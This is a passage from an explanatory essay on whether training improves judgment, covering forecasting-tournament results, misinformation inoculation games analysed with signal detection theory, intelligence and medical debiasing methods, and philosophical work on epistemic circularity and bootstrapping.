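- Wildcards: leave room for accidents and surprises.

The first principle is Ana's new method. Welton Chang and colleagues illustrate it in *Developing expert political judgment* with the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. At the time, 8 of 194 countries (about 4 percent) had or probably had nuclear weapons. Adding chemical and biological weapons raises the figure to 26 countries, or 13 percent, and counting only the Middle East gives 3 of 18, or 17 percent. Evidence about Iraq itself could have justified a much higher estimate, but the official assessments never discussed what starting estimate to use.

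Averaging works because a forecaster who averages the predictions of models that disagree gets a better Brier score than the models get on average, without having to know which model to trust. Suppose one model gives an event a 30 percent chance and another gives it 50 percent, so the forecaster says 40 percent. If the event happens, the models score 0.98 and 0.50, an average of 0.74, and the forecaster scores 0.72 (lower is better). If it doesn't happen, the models average 0.34 and the forecaster scores 0.32.

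Scenario training, which the project tested only in the first year, was closer to what intelligence analysts already learned. People practiced questioning their assumptions, imagining the best and worst cases, and checking that their probabilities added up.

### Four years of scores

Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained forecasters in each of the four years. The last column gives the effect size, calculated from scores they had adjusted for each question's difficulty.

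| Year and training | Forecasters (untrained / trained) | Mean Brier score (untrained / trained) | Reported improvement | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, probability | 152 / 119 | 0.42 / 0.38 | 10% | 0.46 |
| Year 1, scenario | 152 / 113 | 0.42 / 0.38 | 11% | 0.50 |
| Year 2 | 194 / 205 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 12% | 0.60 |
| Year 3 | 116 / 97 | 0.34 / 0.32 | 6% | 0.33 |
| Year 4 | 131 / 102 | 0.38 / 0.35 | 7% | 0.28 |

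All these differences are statistically significant. In the text on year 4, the researchers swap the two groups, so the untrained forecasters appear to have done better. This must be a slip, because the researchers give the number of untrained forecasters there as 102, but elsewhere in the article they count 119 untrained newcomers that year.

The gains are proportionally similar to the one Ana would make by changing her old 5 percent forecast to the true base rate, which would lower her score from 0.31 to 0.28. The effect sizes are at least as large as the average of 0.26 for training against biases, but they aren't strictly comparable. Each forecaster's score is an average over dozens of questions, which removes much of the luck, so scores vary less between forecasters and the same improvement equals more standard deviations.

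Trained people were still more accurate than untrained people at the end of each tournament, eight to ten months after the training, though they could reopen the material whenever they wanted. Experience alone helped much less. Untrained forecasters in their second year scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. Training also seems to add less when people work in teams. In the second year, untrained people who worked alone were much less accurate than everyone else, but trained and untrained team members scored the same in the last week of a question.

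Chang and colleagues left out of the table anyone who had answered 30 questions or fewer. Trained people answered fewer questions in the first year, and the group sizes suggest that more of them were left out. If these were mostly weak forecasters, leaving them out would make the training look more effective than it was. But Mellers and colleagues included nearly everyone in their analysis of the first year and still found a clear benefit. The effect was largest in the second year, when the limit removed only a few people from either group.

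Another problem is that everyone forecast the same events, and only 85 questions closed in the first year. If training made people more doubtful that anything would change, and little changed that year, all the trained forecasters would do well. One question was whether a clash involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the tournament's organizers counted this as such a clash. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Adding forecasters doesn't cancel out luck that can affect all the trained ones at once, but adding questions does. Trained forecasters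 did better on a new set of questions in each of the four years.

### Which part of the training helped

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used. Those who ticked comparison classes averaged 0.17 on the project's adjusted scale, where lower is better. The average was 0.42 for all explanations with a ticked box, 0.37 for trained forecasters' explanations without one, and 0.49 for untrained forecasters' explanations.

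Nobody assigned the principles at random, so the correlation doesn't establish that comparison classes made the forecasts better. People who think of a comparison class may just be better with numbers, and numeracy predicted accuracy in all four years. The post-mortem result shows how misleading such a correlation can be. Forecasts with that box ticked had by far the worst average, 1.04, probably because people conduct post-mortems after they have gotten something wrong.

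Trained forecasters also reported using comparison classes too rarely to explain the whole benefit, ticking that box for only 580 of their 6,714 explanations. If those 580 had scored like the rest, the trained group's average would have risen from about 0.40 to 0.43, only a quarter of the way to the untrained group's 0.49. Forecasters may have used the principle more often than they ticked the box.

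More frequent updating explains perhaps a fifth of the benefit of training. Trained and untrained people made similar numbers of forecasts in total, but the trained ones concentrated on fewer questions and returned to them more often. In the first year they made 1.58 forecasts per question, against 1.35 for untrained people, and in the third year 4.27 against 1.90. Chang and colleagues estimated that updating accounted for about 0.02 of a difference of 0.12 on the adjusted scale in the first year, and for 0.02 of 0.09 in the third. They say updating helped explain the effect in three years, but their results show a significant contribution only in these two. Even the estimate of a fifth is uncertain, because diligent people may both update more and forecast better for other reasons.

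Another possibility is that training made people's judgments less erratic. Researchers used a statistical model, described in *Bias, Information, Noise*, to divide the tournament's gains into three parts: bias (error in a consistent direction), information (what forecasters know that bears on the outcome), and noise (random scatter in their judgments). The project intended the training to reduce bias, but Ville Satopää, who helped develop the model, said the training had reduced only noise, in remarks quoted on the blog Commoncog.

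A small amount of noise is enough to matter. If an event has probability p and a forecaster says f, the expected Brier score is

2p(1 − p) + 2(f − p)²

The forecaster can't do anything about the first term. Suppose the right answer for a certain kind of loan is 20 percent, but Ana says 6 percent on some days and 34 percent on others. Her average is right, so she has no bias, but the second term adds 2 × 0.14², or about 0.04, to her score. Untrained forecasters scored worse than trained ones by the same amount in the first year. A fixed starting point, such as a base rate, would reduce this scatter even though Ana has no bias to correct.

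### Better explanations from newcomers, but not better forecasts

A recent analysis of the same tournament is less favorable. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to score people's explanations of their forecasts for features such as statistical reasoning, reliance on facts and oversimplification. They then compared 214 trained newcomers from the second, third and fourth years with 199 untrained ones.

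The training changed how people reasoned, or at least how they explained their reasoning. Trained newcomers wrote longer explanations, averaging 42.5 words against 29.0. Even after the researchers adjusted for length, the explanations contained more statistical reasoning and more facts, as the training recommended. But the trained newcomers' forecasts were no more accurate (d = 0.01). With groups of this size, the true effect is probably between about −0.2 and 0.2, which is below every figure in the table above.

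Chang and colleagues also looked at newcomers separately and found improvements of 10, 3 and 7 percent in the same three years, none of them significant alone. Combined, these results give an effect of roughly 0.28, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The two teams disagree partly because they studied different people. Chang and colleagues required more than 30 questions, while Karvetski and colleagues could use only people who had written explanations long enough to score. Both requirements depend on what people did after the training, so neither team compared the full randomly assigned groups. Because training made people write more, the second requirement probably let in some trained forecasters whose untrained counterparts had written too little to be included.

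The evidence that training improves forecasts is strongest for the first two years, when Mellers and colleagues compared nearly all participants. It is doubtful that the training helped newcomers in the last two years.

Karvetski and colleagues also show that it is hard to judge a forecast by its explanation. In the final year, other forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 explanations on a scale that rewarded good use of CHAMPS KNOW. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecasts. Their correlation with length, measured as the square root of the word count, was 0.62, although longer explanations did not go with better forecasts. Among people with at least ten rated explanations, the correlation between a person's average rating and accuracy was higher, at 0.40. A colleague who reads one of Ana's loan reports can tell very little about whether her forecast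 is good, but after reading ten or more he would have a reasonable idea of how good a forecaster she is.

### Skill at forecasting or skill at the tournament

People in the tournament chose which questions to answer and when, and both choices can affect a score. Suppose that 17 of 100 new restaurants close in a year, 15 of them by the end of November. An officer who forecasts in January and gives each restaurant a 17 percent chance of closing will score about 0.28. Another officer waits until December 1, when she can see which 15 have closed, and gives each of the other 85 a 2 percent chance. Her average score will be about 0.04, seven times better, although she doesn't reason any better than the first officer.

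The project averaged a person's score on a question over the days after that person's first forecast, so people who waited were not penalized for the earlier days. It adjusted for difficulty by comparing people only with others who had answered the same question. People therefore couldn't gain an advantage by picking questions that everyone finds easy, but someone who follows Italian politics could still gain one by answering only questions about Italy.

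In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2024), published in the same journal as the original results, Hauenstein and colleagues reanalyzed the first two years with item response theory. This is a family of statistical models that test designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. The models estimate a latent ability for each person, meaning one that nobody can observe directly and that has to be inferred from the answers. In the simplest version, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

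1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Say Omar has an ability of 0 and answers easy questions with a difficulty of −1. He will get 73 percent of them right. Lena has an ability of 1 but chooses hard questions with a difficulty of 1, and gets only 50 percent right. Their raw scores put them in the wrong order. If enough other people answer both kinds of question, the model can work out which kind is harder and rank Lena first.

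Forecasting needs a more complicated version, because people give probabilities instead of right or wrong answers and a question gets easier as its deadline approaches. Hauenstein and colleagues added variables for behavior they considered separate from ability, which according to Mellers were the choice of questions and the timing of forecasts. In the models that fitted the data best, the benefits of training and teamwork shrank, largely disappeared or, in some cases, reversed.

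The estimated effect of training can reverse even when trained people have better scores. For example, untrained people might forecast early and score 0.40, while trained people forecast later and score 0.38 (lower is better). If people who forecast that late usually score 0.36, the model will adjust its estimate of the trained group's ability downward, to below that of the untrained group.

Mellers replied in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that accurate forecasters need skill in choosing questions and timing forecasts. This is reasonable for an investor, who can ignore companies she doesn't understand and wait for the next quarterly report. It is less convincing for Ana, who has to judge whoever applies and can't wait until December to see which restaurants have survived. If training only made people better at choosing questions and waiting,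 she would gain little from it.

There is some evidence that timing was not the whole explanation. Mellers and colleagues adjusted for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question, and the effect of training remained significant in both years. They also compared forecasts made at the same stage. Among people working alone in the first year, forecasts from a question's first week scored 0.40 with probability training and 0.44 without it. Waiting for weeks can't explain that difference, but trained people could have chosen easier questions, since these scores were not adjusted for difficulty.

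Random assignment can settle only part of this dispute. Researchers assigned the training at random, so if the comparison includes nearly everyone, a difference in scores too large to be luck must come from the training in some way. The first two years provide good evidence of such a difference. But people chose which questions to answer and when. Once researchers adjust for those choices, they are no longer comparing the randomly assigned groups, and their result depends on whether their model describes the choices correctly. This applies to Mellers and colleagues' adjustments as much as to Hauenstein and colleagues' model. Trained people probably did score better, and both sides could accept that while disagreeing about why.

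### A trial with fixed questions

Mellers proposed to resolve the disagreement through an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers with opposing views design and run together. The researchers would vary only training and teamwork. Everyone would forecast the same events within the same period, so trained people could not gain an advantage by choosing their questions or waiting to forecast. In August 2026, the Mack Institute, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, still listed the study as a funded proposal and gave no results.

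*Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports that scholars who had completed such a project most often came away with a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a winner. In this case, if trained people still did better when the questions and timing were fixed, it would be hard to maintain that training only improves tactics. But if they did not, Mellers could still argue that the study had removed some of the skills that training improves.

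A later tournament addressed some weaknesses of the first. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to about 30 minutes of training or to popular forecasting articles with no advice on accuracy. The articles served as a placebo, which the Good Judgment Project's untrained groups didn't have. The scoring also gave people less reason to wait, because the researchers filled in the days before each person's first forecast with the median score of their group. Trained forecasters did better by 0.56 standard deviations, about as much as in the Good Judgment Project's best year. But the researchers report this result in a single sentence without a margin of error, and people again chose their own questions.

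Ana's bank could avoid the dispute by running its own trial. It could choose at random which officers take the course, hand out applications in the order they arrive, and require a forecast for each loan on the day it decides on it. If training lowered the officers' average score by 10 percent, from 0.28 to about 0.25, the bank would need about 10,000 forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Fifty officers making three forecasts a week each would take about fifteen months to produce that many.

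## How can a change look like an improvement without being one?

Ten thousand forecasts take a long time to collect, so Ana's bank may prefer to quiz its officers before and after the course. But officers can do better on a quiz without judging loans any better. They may have learned how to handle that type of question, improved through taking the quiz twice, or guessed which answers the trainer hopes for. They may also have become more likely to say no, which raises their scores on any test where "no" is usually right.

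### Format, practice and guesswork

Suppose every exercise in Ana's course gives a base rate and then a vivid story that has no bearing on the answer. She soon learns to ignore the story and write down the base rate. If the quiz has the same format, she will get full marks. At work, though, an applicant's story sometimes matters. An applicant who already runs three profitable restaurants deserves a better forecast than the average applicant, but Ana's new habit would lead her to give the base rate anyway.

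Training against misinformation may have a similar problem. Psychological inoculation teaches people to recognize manipulative techniques, such as emotional language, by showing them examples in advance. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, accept that trained people recognize these techniques better when asked about them directly. It is less clear whether they notice the techniques unprompted while scrolling, and as the title suggests, inoculation had only limited effects in a social media feed.

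Researchers can reduce the effect of practice by using new questions after the training, but the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. In the online game *Bad News*, people spend about 15 minutes playing a creator of fake news. In an experiment in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, 968 players rated the reliability of one set of headlines before the game and another set after it. Some players got set A first and others set B. The table shows their average ratings of the false headlines, where lower is better.

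| Order | Before the game | After the game |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2.66 (set A) | 2.40 (set B) |
| B, then A | 2.36 (set B) | 2.41 (set A) |

Players who started with set A seem to have improved by 0.26 points, while those who started with set B seem to have gotten slightly worse. But people found set B less believable from the start. When each set is compared with itself, believability fell by 0.25 for set A and rose by 0.04 for set B, so the average improvement was only about 0.1. If the researchers had used only one order, they could have reported more than twice that improvement, or none.

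A control group also helps show whether a change caused an improvement. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed a trial of *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. A week after playing, people had improved at telling true posts from false ones, but people who had played Tetris had improved too, probably because the posts in the later test were easier to judge.

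Tetris is a poor control for participants guessing which answers researchers want. *Good News about Bad News*, by Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), reports that playing *Bad News*, a game about inventing fake news, made people rate false headlines as less reliable, with an effect size of 0.60. The ratings of the control group, who played Tetris, barely changed, which the researchers say should reduce the concern that participants were giving the answers they thought were wanted. But people who have just spent a quarter of an hour inventing fake news can guess what the researchers hope to see much more easily than people who have just played Tetris.

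### Rejecting more of everything

Consider someone who judges 100 bad arguments and 100 good ones before a course in critical thinking, and the same numbers afterward.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad arguments accepted | 60 | 40 |
| Good arguments accepted | 90 | 70 |
| Errors on bad arguments | 60 | 40 |
| Errors on good arguments | 10 | 30 |
| Total errors | 70 | 70 |

A test with only bad arguments would show that her errors had fallen by a third. But she now also rejects 20 more good arguments, so her total number of errors is the same as before.

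Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a person's judgments of arguments might change, which are a change in her response bias and a change in her discrimination. It assumes that every argument gives her some impression of strength, and that she accepts the argument if this impression is above a cutoff. Good arguments seem stronger on average, but some bad arguments seem stronger than some good ones. Her response bias is her general tendency to accept or reject arguments, which depends on the cutoff. Her discrimination is her ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, whatever her response bias.

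If the impressions of each kind of argument follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(share of good arguments accepted) − z(share of bad arguments accepted)

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A d′ of 0 means that she can't tell the two kinds apart at all. Her results are

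before: z(0.90) − z(0.60) = 1.282 − 0.253 ≈ 1.03
after: z(0.70) − z(0.40) = 0.524 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.78

She became worse at telling good arguments from bad, although her total errors did not change. She used to accept arguments too readily, so some extra caution should have helped her. If she had only raised her cutoff until she accepted 40 bad arguments, she would still have accepted 78 good ones, for a total of 62 errors. Her weaker ability to tell them apart added eight errors to that total.

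The same calculation shows why researchers can't measure judgment by subtracting one acceptance rate from the other. Before the course, she accepted 30 more good arguments than bad ones. Raising her cutoff alone would have widened this gap to 38, which looks like better judgment even though d′ would have stayed at 1.03.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe research on whether witnesses should see the people in a police lineup one at a time or all together. Researchers used to compare the methods by dividing the rate of correct identifications by the rate of false ones, and concluded that one at a time was better. But this ratio tends to rise when witnesses become more reluctant to pick anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that correct identifications fall from 60 to 40 percent and false ones from 20 to 10 percent. The ratio rises from 3 to 4, but d′, which measures how well witnesses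 distinguish guilty suspects from innocent ones, falls from about 1.09 to 1.03. In 2012, other researchers measured discrimination separately from caution and found that showing everyone together worked better.

Total errors also depend on what share of the arguments a person meets are good. If nine out of ten are good, the errors made by the woman in the example would rise from 15 to 31 per hundred arguments. If nine out of ten are bad, they would fall from 55 to 39. A bank that loses far more on a failed loan than it earns on a good one might want its officers to reject more applications, but it could tell them to do that without paying for a course.

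One person's d′ is also a rough estimate. Chance alone could easily produce a drop from 1.03 to 0.78, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.28 with 100 arguments of each kind in each test. Researchers would need about 1,000 good and 1,000 bad arguments both before and after the course to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of that size, though they could spread the arguments over several people.

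### Do games help people recognize fake news?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied signal detection to data from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, with 17,867 participants. Participants had rated headlines or posts on a seven-point scale, and the researchers treated each point as a possible cutoff. They plotted the share of true items above each cutoff against the share of false ones, and measured the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 for someone guessing and 1 for someone who always rates true items higher. This measure does not require the bell curves for true and false items to have equal width.

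| | Better discrimination (d) | More caution (d) |
|---|---|---|
| People who played a game | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Control groups | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The difference in caution was statistically significant, but the difference in discrimination was not. Most of the original researchers had concluded that the games help people spot misinformation, partly because their studies focused on false headlines. In one paper, people rated 18 false headlines and only three true ones, and the main analysis left out the true ones.

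Players may have become suspicious of news in general. They may also have learned to recognize emotional or polarizing language and then found it in reputable newspapers too. In some studies, they could have noticed during the test that most headlines were false and adjusted their answers, although this can't explain the results for *Go Viral!*, whose test had equal numbers of true and false posts.

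More caution is especially unhelpful if people already doubt too much. Pfander reports in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* that people made more errors on true news than on false news in 203 of 303 results.

Defenders of inoculation have replied with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable information without making them more skeptical overall.

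The two analyses conflict less than their titles suggest. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham failed to find an improvement in discrimination in a smaller set of experiments, but the estimate of 0.08 has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so they did not rule out a modest one. The disagreement about caution is harder to explain.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford says the new analysis was rigorous enough to move him back toward thinking that inoculation works. But he also points out that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation. If the experiments share a flaw, such as using false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more experiments like them doesn't remove it. Ana has the same problem with graduates of the same course, whose reports all depend on one charming teacher.

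Results from other researchers are less favorable. Stafford mentions an independent study that found more skepticism but no better discrimination. An earlier study in India had found better discrimination after *Bad News*, but it had no control group and everyone saw the same headlines in the same order. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) tested the game again with Indian headlines and found no evidence of improvement. Inoculation may improve discrimination slightly, but the case would be much stronger if researchers with no stake in the method found the same improvement.

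### A method for spies

Professions sometimes adopt a method because it seems sensible, and test it much later. Intelligence agencies did this with structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to protect analysts from bias. After the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, a 2004 law required American agencies to use them.

The analysis of competing hypotheses is one of the best-known methods. Its developer, Richards Heuer, called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). After removing evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, the analyst adds up only the negative ratings and chooses the hypothesis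 with the least evidence against it.

A method that ignores positive ratings can favor an explanation with hardly any evidence for it. Suppose Ana wants to know whether a restaurant lost customers because of roadworks or bad food. Four pieces of evidence strongly support roadworks and one strongly contradicts it, so roadworks scores −2. For bad food, one piece is weakly in favor, one is weakly against and three are neutral, so bad food scores −1. The method therefore favors bad food.

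Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, randomly assigned 50 British analysts either to learn the method and use it on a problem or to solve the same problem however they liked. In the problem, a detained man belonged to one of four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. The analysts read how common twelve characteristics were in each tribe and which of them the man had, then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe. By Bayes' rule, treating the characteristics as independent within a tribe, the correct probabilities were 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent, respectively.

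Analysts who used the method were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others. The difference could be due to chance, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from 2 points in favor of the method to 11 points against it. Mandel and colleagues go too far in concluding that analysts did better without the method, but a large benefit on this kind of problem is very unlikely.

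The method did improve one skill, judging which characteristics were useful for identifying the tribe. Its users' ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts. If the researchers had tested only this skill, the method would have looked very successful. But the users who rated the characteristics better did not give more accurate probabilities.

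Neither group did well. Someone who ignored all the evidence about the man and repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have been off by only 9.5 points. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that analysts were less likely to use the base rates if they used the method, which has no step for using them. For Ana, the method could undo the change she is trying to make.

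Mandel and colleagues also found that the method's users ranked the tribes no better. This addresses a possible objection that the method is meant for ranking hypotheses, not for estimating probabilities. Real intelligence problems are messier, with unreliable sources and unclear hypotheses, but the researchers see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem would help with a hard one. This is only an argument, though, and a table could be more useful when there is too much evidence to keep in mind. Heuer also recommended the method because it leaves a record of how analysts reached their conclusions, a benefit that this experiment did not measure.

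People may also use the method incorrectly. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020) found that participants failed to apply it properly, but also that they showed no bias toward guilt for it to correct. A method that people can't follow after ordinary training is a poor choice for an agency, even if it would work if people applied it correctly.

### Doctors who look again

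In medicine, a cognitive forcing strategy is a rule that makes doctors stop and check for a particular error. For example, a doctor who has found one fracture on an X-ray looks for another. *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) argued that most diagnostic errors in emergency departments come from errors in thinking and are "highly preventable." Medical schools began to teach such strategies without experimental evidence that the teaching worked, according to *The Effectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Decrease Diagnostic Error*, which reported an exploratory study of 56 students.

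*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) describes a larger trial with a control group. In the trial, 145 final-year medical students attended a 90-minute seminar on avoiding two errors: stopping after finding one diagnosis, and choosing a common diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. Another 46 had free study time instead. More than three weeks later, the researchers included six test cases in a 48-question exam.

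Two of the cases had a second diagnosis that students could miss. Two others had only one, to catch students who had learned to add a second diagnosis whether or not it was there. Like the questions with good evidence in the critical thinking class, these single-diagnosis cases make it possible to tell whether students became more skilled or only more inclined to give a particular answer.

| | Trained | Untrained |
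|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Gave a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found the uncommon correct diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Students in both groups were more likely to give a second diagnosis when there wasn't one. Judged on the first pair of cases alone, a seminar that taught students to always add a diagnosis would have looked like a success.

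The trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 20 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a real gain of 10 points. The researchers also assigned students by the date of their rotation, not at random. A single seminar may be too little training, although Sherbino and colleagues say their earlier study found no effect even right after the training. The researchers suggest that the strategies might help experienced doctors more, because students may not yet make the quick, intuitive diagnoses that the strategies are meant to correct.

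*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial in which mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. But the trial used written cases designed to provoke those errors. If the obvious diagnosis was wrong in all of them, people could have scored better just by distrusting obvious diagnoses. That habit could cause mistakes in a real clinic, where the obvious diagnosis is usually right.

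Such training may also address the wrong problem. In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016), Norman, Monteiro and colleagues point out that much of the evidence for cognitive biases comes from psychology students answering questions that require no expertise. Doctors may make many of their mistakes because they don't know enough about a disease, and checking for bias won't supply that knowledge.

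### Tests that a useless change would fail

The table lists ways to catch each of these failures.

| Why scores improve | What the test needs |
|---|---|
| People learned its format | Unfamiliar problems that nobody connects with the course, including some where the taught shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| They practiced | An untrained group that takes the same tests, with the order of the questions reversed for half of each group |
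| They guessed what the trainer wanted | A comparison course that people also expect to help, and answers scored against real outcomes |
| They reject more of everything | Good and bad cases of similar difficulty, scored for discrimination and caution separately |
| They improved at one step only | A score for the final judgment |

Ana's bank could build such a test from old loan files, since it already knows which restaurants closed. It could randomly assign 25 officers to the course on base rates and 25 to an equally appealing course on another subject, such as negotiation. Each officer would then judge 40 files of restaurants that survived and 40 of restaurants that closed, giving 1,000 judgments of each kind per group. If officers were equally skilled and files equally hard, that would give the bank roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 in d′. Because both vary,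 the bank would need somewhat more judgments.

The bank should not tell officers that half of the restaurants closed, because those who had learned to use base rates would then start from 50 percent instead of looking up the real figure. It should also score their probabilities on a separate set of files with the usual share of closures, since an officer can rank restaurants well and still overestimate how many will fail. The files still cover only approved applicants. The bank never learned what happened to the restaurants it turned away, so the test can't show whether the course helps officers recognize good applicants they would once have rejected.

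## Can a method of reasoning vouch for itself?

Suppose the bank runs its test on old loan files, and the officers who took the course do better. A manager still has to read the results, remember how the test worked and decide whether luck could explain the difference. She does this with her eyesight, memory and habits of reasoning. If someone asked why she trusts those, she would have to use them again to answer.

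The philosopher William Alston coined the term "epistemic circularity" for relying on a method to show that the same method is reliable. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) gives the example of someone who sees a goldfinch outside a kitchen window. Another person can check by looking too, but then she relies on her own eyes. A camera could record the scene, but somebody has to look at the photographs. Even a science of birds exact enough to infer the goldfinch's presence, as astronomers inferred Neptune's before seeing it, would rest on earlier observations.

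Less direct arguments for trusting our senses are also circular. Our senses help us predict and control events, and different observers usually agree about what is in front of them. But we find out whether a prediction came true by looking, and whether observers agree by listening to them.

Alston distinguishes this from the cruder mistake of using a conclusion as its own premise. Suppose someone checks a large sample of beliefs based on sight, finds that 97 percent were true, and concludes that sight is reliable. Her premises are about things like trees and goldfinches, and none of them is that sight is reliable. She assumed this only in practice, by trusting her eyes when she checked the beliefs.

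Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use information from that source. He thinks this is plausibly true of perception, memory, introspection and reasoning itself. Ana's habit of starting from a base rate is not basic, because she can compare her forecasts with what happened to the restaurants. That comparison depends on her memory and arithmetic, but not on base rates.

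### What a circular argument can still do

Alston concludes that a circular argument can give someone a good reason to believe its conclusion. Most of us think that a person who sees a tree, and has no reason to suspect a trick, is justified in believing that a tree is there without first showing that her eyes are reliable. If so, she can collect many such beliefs and infer from them that her eyes are generally reliable.

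A critic might insist that someone who sees a tree needs a justified belief that her eyes are reliable before she can be justified in believing the tree is there. Alston replies that the critic could then make the same demand again. If seeing the tree isn't enough without that belief, why should the two together be enough without a further justified belief that the combination is reliable? The demands never end, so we have to stop somewhere, and he sees no reason not to stop at the beginning and accept that seeing the tree is enough.

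The argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts her eyes, since she would doubt the premises too. No one can complete what Alston calls a fully reflective justification, which requires defending every premise used, then every premise of those defenses, and so on. People have only a few sources of belief, so they would soon have to rely on one that they were still trying to defend. Alston compares this to tying things down with rope, since we can tie down any belief we like but can't also tie down every rope we use.

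This is reassuring about eyesight but not much help in choosing between methods. A fortune-teller could check her crystal ball's answers by consulting the crystal ball, and her argument would have the same form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes Alston's later admission that we can't use such arguments to separate the sources we should trust from the ones we shouldn't. If sight is reliable and crystal balls are not, then on his account only the argument for sight has justified premises. But someone who doesn't already know which source is reliable can't find out from the arguments.

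### The driver who checks a gauge by reading it

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel made the problem harder to dismiss with a story about a driver named Roxanne. She doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable, although it is. One day she sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She infers from these two beliefs that the gauge was right. She repeats this on many days, at many fuel levels, never finds an error, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

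Nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge, but it is hard to say which step was wrong. Vogel aimed the story at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge and her eyesight are both reliable, so on that view her beliefs about the tank are justified, and so are her beliefs that the gauge was right. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping, after the impossible feat of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps.

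The problem arises even if Roxanne doesn't generalize from many days of readings. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum imagines that she somehow knows the gauge is either always right or always wrong. She could then "prove" its reliability from a single reading.

In 2002, Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects many theories besides reliabilism. It arises for any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. But if we must first know that every source is reliable, we end up knowing nothing. To learn that a source is reliable, we have to know that some of the beliefs it gives us are true, and for that we need either the same source or another one whose reliability we have already established. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this puzzle to the ancient skeptics.

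Titelbaum's diagnosis doesn't depend on settling this. Roxanne knows before she starts that she will find a match whatever the gauge reads. He calls this a "no-lose investigation," because it might support the claim that the gauge is reliable but could never count against it. In another of his examples, a king wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The king will hear the same kind of stories either way, so they should not change his mind.

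The likelihood ratio supports the same conclusion. Roxanne is certain to find a match whether or not the gauge works, so the ratio is 1. If she initially gave the gauge a 50 percent chance of working, she should still give it 50 percent after a hundred readings.

Suppose she uses a dipstick instead. A working gauge will always agree with it, and a broken one will agree, say, 40 percent of the time. Each agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5. After three agreements at different fuel levels, the combined ratio is 2.5³, or about 15.6, and her confidence should rise to 94 percent. This works even though she has to trust her eyes to read the dipstick.

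People can easily turn a real test into a no-lose investigation. Ana would do this if she took every good forecast as proof that her new method works and blamed every bad one on applying it carelessly. Even hundreds of recorded outcomes would then give her no evidence about the method.

### Harmful and harmless circles

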